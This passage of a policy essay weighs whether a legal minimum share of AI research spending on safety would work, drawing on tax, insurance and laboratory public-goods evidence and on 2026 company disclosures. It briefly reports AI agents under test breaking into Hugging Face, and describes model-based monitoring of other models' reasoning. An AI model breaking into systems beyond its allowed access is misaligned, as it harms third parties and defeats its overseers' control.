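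Opponents of a minimum also worry that it will drive out smaller companies. State staffing rules for nursing homes seem to have had little such effect. A 2026 study by Werner and colleagues, as described by the health policy institute Penn LDI, found that rules in force between 2010 and 2023 raised staffing with minimal effect on homes' finances and closures. However, requiring AI developers to spend a quarter of their research budgets on safety would be a far larger burden than 5% more nursing hours.

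Compliance was patchy. According to the Economic Policy Institute, over half of American nursing homes broke a staffing standard on at least one day in 2018, and 7% did so on at least 30 days. An annual average would hide most of these lapses. Similarly, AI developers might meet a yearly minimum by running safety jobs on chips that would otherwise be idle, and still rush the tests just before a release.

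### How Chinese companies relabelled expenses as research

All these companies had to find the money, but a company can comply more cheaply by relabelling other spending as the kind required. The best measurement of relabelling comes from a Chinese tax policy that rewarded research spending without requiring it. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied companies that could cut their income tax rate from 25% to 15% if their research spending reached a set share of sales and they met some other conditions. After a 2008 reform, the share was 3% for large companies and up to 6% for small ones.

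With a cut-off like this, a small increase in research spending can save a company much more in tax. For example, a large company with sales of 1,000 and a profit of 100 saves about 10 in tax if it raises its research spending from 29 to 30. Many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify, and few reported slightly less. That alone doesn't show whether they did more research, because a company that actually spent the extra 1 would look the same as one that only changed its accounts.

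To distinguish real research from relabelled expenses, Chen and colleagues used Chinese tax records, which list research separately from other administrative expenses. An increase in real research would not be expected to reduce a company's other administrative expenses. But these fell abruptly at the cut-offs, as they would if companies had moved some of them under the research heading. Chen and colleagues had already reported this kind of relabelling in 2017.

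They then built a model of how a company chooses between real research and relabelling. In the model, only real research makes a company more productive later, so productivity data help to separate the two. They estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported research, and that the policy did increase real research.

If AI developers relabelled at the same rate, about 19 percentage points of a reported 25% safety share would be real safety work. That is still almost four times the 5% Gan assumes as a starting point. But with a minimum of 6%, a developer starting at 5% would need to report only one more percentage point, and relabelling at the Chinese rate would cover all of it.

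The rate of relabelling could well be higher for AI. A developer could pass off other research as safety research more easily than Chinese companies could pass off office costs as research. Chinese companies with no interest in research could also ignore the tax cut, but a mandate would apply to every developer, and those least interested in safety would have the strongest reason to relabel. A minimum would at least limit relabelling, since developers gain nothing by relabelling more than they need to comply.

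### Safety work that also sells

Some work can truthfully be labeled safety work even though it also helps sales. Even without a law, a company would pay to train its model to follow instructions, because that makes a better product. The training also makes the model less likely to do things its user didn't intend. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model over a hundred times its size without this training.

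The share of dual-purpose work that counts as safety spending could matter more than the minimum itself. Suppose a developer with a research budget of 100 spends 5 on research that serves only safety and 20 on training models to follow instructions. A law then sets the minimum for safety at 25% of the budget.

| How much of the instruction training counts | Safety share before the law | Extra safety spending required |
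|---|---|---|
| All of it | 25% | 0 |
| Half of it | 15% | 10 |
| None of it | 5% | 20 |

A 25% minimum either changes nothing or forces the developer to spend five times as much on research that serves only safety, depending on what counts as safety spending. Under Bengio and colleagues' broad list of safety work, a lot of product work would count.

India dealt with this by excluding anything a company would do in the normal course of business, even cutting its own pollution. If lawmakers copied that rule for AI, developers could no longer claim credit for making their chatbots more helpful, but they might also get no credit for testing a dangerous model before release. The strict definition would push the money into shared research and exclude most safeguards on a developer's own systems. Lawmakers could compromise by counting only the safeguards that go beyond what a company did before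 the rule, but this would require good records of its earlier work.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tried to separate safety from capability using test results. They gave dozens of models ordinary ability tests, combined each model's results into a single capability score, and checked how closely safety test results followed that score. Some did so closely, including results on tests of truthfulness and knowledge about ethics. Results on several bias tests followed it only weakly, and more capable models had more dangerous knowledge, which made them look less safe. A company could therefore report progress on truthfulness just by building a more capable model.

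Those models are now old, and the same tests may give different results today, but anyone can repeat the method with newer models. A high correlation undermines a developer's claim that a better score proves it spent extra money on safety. It doesn't mean the work was worthless, because a truthful model may be safer whatever made it truthful.

### What an auditor could check

Becker's bill calls for independent verification, and these cases suggest what verifiers could look for. The Chinese method would be a good start, but it needs records of spending under every heading, not only safety. If a developer's safety spending rises from 5 to 25 and its spending on product training falls by 20, while the same people keep working on the same models, most of the increase is probably relabelling. The records should begin before companies expect a minimum, because after that they can change their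 accounts in advance. The quarterly compute reports that California has recommended would help if they started soon enough.

An auditor could then look most closely at companies that report almost exactly the minimum, because they gain the most from relabelling. Such a report isn't evidence of cheating in itself, since an honest company that wants to spend as little as possible would report the same amount.

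Money paid to outsiders is easier to trace than money spent inside the company. American insurers could relabel some spending, because the rule lets them count programmes to improve the quality of care. But those programmes cost only about 1% of premiums, too little to explain a rise of 7 points in the ratio, and Cicala and colleagues found few signs of other adjustments. Insurers mostly counted payments to doctors and hospitals, which keep their own records. Outside testers and university researchers would also have records of what an AI developer paid them. Work inside the company would have no such outside record, so an auditor would have to take a sample of jobs from the chip logs that Dean and Larsen propose, and ask to see the code and the results.

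For a training method, the auditor could also ask for a comparison of the same model trained with and without it. If only the safety results differ, the whole cost should count. If the method also makes the model much better at ordinary tasks, the developer had a commercial reason to use it, and only part of the cost should count. These comparisons take compute, so they would be practical mainly on small models. They also don't work for research that isn't meant to improve a model right away, such as studying how it works internally.

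That kind of research may be the hardest to audit. Honest projects often find nothing, so an auditor can't reject a project because it failed. A company that only wants to comply could therefore fund projects it never expected to succeed. Other safety researchers would be more likely than accountants to notice this, which is a reason to put some of them on the audit team.

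## Where do AI developers' incentives differ from those of laboratory subjects?

The evidence from India, China and American insurance comes from companies, but those companies weren't racing to build something their own staff considered dangerous. The laboratory games are closer to the safety problem in structure, because each player's contribution helps the others, but their subjects were mostly students with small sums at stake. AI developers differ from these subjects in ways that could make a required minimum work better or worse than it did in the laboratory.

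### Rivals' results count too

A student in the standard game keeps their earnings regardless of how much the others earn, but a developer's income depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. Rodriguez, another host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told MIT Technology Review in September 2026 that taking the company far off the frontier would be a horrible strategy, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

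In the standard game, a token in the group account costs the giver 0.4 on balance and earns each of the other three players 0.6. Suppose players also dislike it when the others earn more, so that a rise of 1 in the others' average earnings feels like a loss of k. Giving a token voluntarily then feels like a loss of 0.4 + 0.6k. If a rule makes all four players give one more token, everyone earns 1.4 more, which is worth 1.4 × (1 − k) to each player.

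| Weight on rivals' earnings (k) | Cost of giving one token freely | Gain to each if all four must give one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

Rivalry discourages voluntary contributions, so a minimum has fewer of them to replace. A common minimum also leaves competitors in the same order, which removes their main reason for contributing little. In the race contest, forcing one developer to be safer led the other to increase its own safety effort. In this respect, a minimum should work better among developers than among students, as long as it covers every close rival. But companies that care only about rank gain nothing from a common rule, so they have no reason to support one.

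### Some safety work pays for itself

In the standard game, a contributed token benefits every player equally, but much of what developers spend on safety brings them benefits that rivals don't get, such as an advantage in hiring. Amodei says many of the people Anthropic hired came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi quotes this account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and likes the idea, but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it helps with hiring.

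Liability gives AI developers another private reason to be careful. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for AI systems that go rogue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Amodei wants any new law to leave civil liability in place, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

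A developer that spends on safety because customers, courts or recruits reward it won't stop just because its rivals spend more, so there should be less crowding out than in a game where everyone shares the benefit. But the same spending would count towards a mandated minimum. If a developer already spends 8% of its research budget on such safety work, a 10% minimum requires only another 2% of the budget.

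Reputation is a weaker incentive than the other two, because a practice would no longer attract recruits to Anthropic once the law required it of everyone. The company might look for a new way to stand out, or reduce its spending towards the legal minimum, as India's most generous companies did.

Developers also gain less from safety than it is worth to society. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that developers have some profit motive to be safe if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation, but expects fierce competition to weaken that motive.

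### A few companies that watch each other

Leading AI developers are few, like the members of a laboratory group, but they know one another, expect to compete for years, and act under public scrutiny. They are also much less equal than the members of most such groups, so the Göttingen experiment, in which richer players had to give a larger share, is a better guide to their behavior than games between equals.

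Many laboratory subjects were conditional cooperators. Two leading developers have likewise made their caution depend on what their rivals do, although their policies concern safeguards and pauses rather than spending.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

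According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, and it would announce any adjustment publicly. The clause may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

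A minimum would affect these two conditions differently. OpenAI's depends on how careful its rivals are, so a rule that prevents rivals from being careless makes OpenAI less likely to weaken its safeguards, which would be crowding in. Anthropic's depends on how far ahead it is, and a minimum that slows everyone equally leaves its lead about the same. The rule would not protect either condition from a developer it doesn't cover, such as a Chinese company that catches up or releases a dangerous model.

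Developers also publicly match each other's promises. After Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September 2026 to do the same. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, but thezvi judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Altman promised. One company's move can therefore lead another to follow, though not necessarily to match it fully. If the law set a numerical minimum, it would be easier to see which developers had fallen short.

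Students in several experiments could talk before they chose, and talking helped a good deal. Developers may be afraid to talk because of antitrust law. Felstead lists joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling compute and agreeing to pause among the ways they could cooperate, but warns that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what the law allows. Companies can obey a legal minimum without making an agreement with each other, so the minimum is more valuable to them than to students who can make their own deal.

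A spending minimum may do less for safety work that companies have to do jointly. A shared emergency plan, for example, is a public good of little use until several companies join. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), companies do too little of this kind of preparation under voluntary commitments.

Events in 2026 suggest that this preparation is thin. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its system was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Australia's government says it learned of a separate breach of its health system after 84 days, according to Newsroom America. A spending minimum wouldn't fix this if each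 developer met it by working only on its own models. Lawmakers would have to reserve part of the money for joint work.

### Who decides inside a company?

A student in a laboratory experiment decides alone and answers to nobody. Anthropic's managers now have public shareholders to satisfy. KTVU reported that the company announced its latest training delay eleven days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company wouldn't have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. Any chip OpenAI uses for safety could therefore go to one of those priorities instead.

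AI developers can put commercial deadlines ahead of warnings from staff. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a New York Times report that two employees told executives OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

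The people who make a promise may also not be the ones who allocate the resources. OpenAI pledged compute in 2023, but the team meant to use it had to request it. Executives turned down those requests, and OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge, according to Fortune (2024). A legal minimum would give such a team a requirement to cite when it asks for chips. Laboratory subjects who decide to give a token don't need anyone else to release it, so experiments may understate what a mandate can do inside a company.

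It is harder to know whether feelings such as resentment of control affect decisions made in companies. Fehr and List (2004), in *The Hidden Costs and Returns of Incentives*, compared chief executives in Costa Rica with students. One player sent money to another and could threaten a fine if too little came back. The executives were more trustworthy than the students, but both groups returned less when threatened with a fine. People who run companies can evidently resent control too, although in this game they were deciding about their own money rather than a company's.

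Companies usually decide through groups, and the evidence on whether groups choose more selfishly than individuals is mixed. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews experiments in which groups mostly did. But in *Teams in a Public Goods Experiment with Punishment* (Auerswald, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), teams gave more to a public good than individuals did. No published experiment appears to have imposed a minimum contribution on managers or teams.

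Resentment is probably a small problem here, because leading developers have been asking for rules. According to Diario TI, Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company would hold back further scaling on its own where necessary, but that he believed broader interventions were required. Neither man was asking for a spending minimum. The greater danger is that managers will treat the legal minimum as a target, which they could do without resenting it. Indian companies' spending bunched at 2% of profit, and a safety budget is just as easy to set at exactly the required amount.

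### Staff and founders who care

Some people at AI developers want safety for its own sake. More than 1,000 employees of leading developers signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories included five of Anthropic's seven co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*.

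Founders and researchers who care about safety could make crowding out larger or smaller. A founder who only wants the research done can do less of it when a rival is required to fund it. A researcher who wants to do the work personally gets something like the warm glow that donors get from giving, and so has less reason to cut back. Most safety researchers chose the job over others that paid, or could have paid, better, so this second motive is probably common among them. It's harder to say how common it is among founders.

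Such people can also leave. Fortune (2024) reported in August that only about 16 of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, said that the company needs far more rigour and redundancy, like an airport or a nuclear plant (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI also dismissed three people involved in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and the two sides dispute the reasons (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

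If safety-minded staff gather at one developer, the others lose the people who argue for voluntary safety spending. A mandated minimum would then matter most at those other developers. It would also force them to fill safety posts, though perhaps with people who care less about the work.

### Outsiders bear most of the harm

In the standard game, the benefits of a contributed token stay within the group, so all four players gain if they cooperate fully. But an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the group of developers.

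Suppose that $1 of safety work prevents $10 of expected harm, and that each of four developers would have suffered 2% of that harm. Each gains $0.20 from the work, so together they gain $0.80, which is less than it costs. They wouldn't pay for it even if they could make a perfectly enforceable agreement among themselves. In the laboratory, two thirds or more of subjects preferred a minimum to none, but they were voting for a rule that made them richer. Developers may oppose a minimum even when it is well worth having for everyone else.

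This difference makes a minimum more effective at raising total safety effort, since a company that ignores outsiders has little voluntary spending to withdraw. But in the Czech experiment on carbon offsets, which comes closest to this situation, a low minimum reduced what subjects gave. A low minimum might also reduce a developer's safety spending where that spending depends on the conscience of its staff.

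### They disagree about the risk

Experimenters tell every subject exactly what a contribution is worth, but AI executives disagree about the value of safety effort. Pachocki called for extreme caution in the September essay, while Huang dismissed Amodei's concerns as a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety, a remark that The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* links to the departure of many researchers.

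Suppose a catastrophe would cost a developer 100, and safety work costing 1 would cut the chance of it by a tenth. A developer that puts the chance at 20% expects the work to save it 2, so it would pay for the work without a rule. A developer that puts the chance at 5% expects to save only 0.5, so it wouldn't. A mandated minimum would make the second developer spend more, and because it has almost no voluntary safety work to cut back in response, total safety effort should rise.

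A developer that doubts the value of safety work also has the least reason to spend the required money well. In a laboratory experiment, a compulsory token adds the same amount to the public good even if the student contributing it thinks the good is worthless, but a company can meet a spending minimum with a weak team and routine tests. When developers disagree about the value of safety work, a minimum is therefore more effective at raising spending than at raising safety.

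### What do developers spend now?

An experimenter can count every token, but outsiders can't measure what AI developers spend on safety, and the companies reveal little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but gave no number. OpenAI's one well-known figure, 20% of its computing resources, came to cover much more work. The 2023 pledge was for research on controlling AI far more intelligent than people, but in an August 2024 post, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% to safety efforts across the entire company.

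The clearest recent figure comes from Chen's September interview, in which he said that OpenAI had moved between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training new models to safety work, especially monitoring, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI hasn't said what share went to safety before the move. If it was 5%, the starting point that Gan assumes for a typical developer, it would now be 10–15%. A 10% minimum would then require nothing more of OpenAI, while ptd's 25% minimum would still require an increase.

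Monitoring may account for most of that shift. OpenAI's new system uses models to monitor another model's actions and reasoning. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, this adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers. Monitoring therefore uses another 5% of OpenAI's compute if the covered work uses a quarter of it, and 10% if the work uses half. Such monitoring protects only the developer's own systems, so rivals can't free ride on it.

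A developer's safety share can also rise without any extra safety work. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of its workloads would stay paused until they met a new security standard, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. If a developer uses 5 of its 100 units of compute for safety and then pauses 45 units of capability research, safety work still uses 5 units, but its share of the compute still running rises from 5% to 9%.

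Anthropic has given staff numbers instead. It first moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that more than 100 others would follow, including senior technical leaders. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week delay to the company's next model, and called the delay substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Because rivals are that close, the delay seems to go beyond what Anthropic's February policy requires.

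Developers have shown other signs of restraint. In October, Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin's *“I take responsibility”* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow releases and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back. But according to Rodriguez, OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra after testers told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

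So both companies increased their safety effort with no spending rule in force. They may have been responding to each other, as developers do in the race contest, but the Hugging Face attack is at least as good an explanation because it alarmed everyone at once. Anthropic also didn't follow OpenAI immediately. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, The Next Web reported.

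The increase may not last. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. In laboratory games without a minimum, giving usually starts high and then declines. If developers behave the same way once the alarm fades, a minimum close to today's spending would add little this year but could prevent a later fall.

Almost all of these figures are the companies' own claims. The four assessors at OpenAI are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all specialise in testing or examining AI models. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. According to thezvi, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish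 it independently. The assessors' first task is to examine OpenAI's models and safeguards. Nobody appears to have asked them to check how much OpenAI spends on safety, and no outside body seems to have verified the 5–10% of compute figure or Anthropic's staff moves.

Developers could meet part of a spending minimum by relabelling other work as safety, whereas in every experiment with a compulsory contribution, the compulsory tokens went into the group account. Of the differences between developers and laboratory subjects, this one counts most clearly against a minimum.

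In the table, "more" means that a minimum should raise total safety effort by more than the experiments suggest, and "less" means the opposite.

| Laboratory feature | Developer counterpart | Effect of a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects keep what they earn, whatever others earn | Customers, investors and researchers favour the leader | More, if the rule covers all close rivals |
| A contribution benefits every player equally | Customers, courts and recruits reward some safety work | Mixed: less crowding out, but the minimum binds less often |
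| Small groups, usually anonymous and equal | A few unequal companies that compete for years in public | More where a company's caution depends on its rivals' caution; less for joint work |
| One person decides and answers to nobody | Executives answer to investors and allocate resources among teams | Mixed: safety teams gain a claim, but the legal figure can become a target |
| Subjects have no staff to keep | Some staff and founders value safety for its own sake, and can leave | Mixed: more where they have left, less where they care only about the total |
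| The benefits usually stay within the group | Outsiders bear most of the harm | More, though companies may resist the rule and a low minimum may weaken conscience |
| Everyone knows what a contribution is worth | Executives disagree about the size of the risk | More spending, but less safety for the money |
| The experimenter counts every token | Companies report their own figures and can relabel work | Less |
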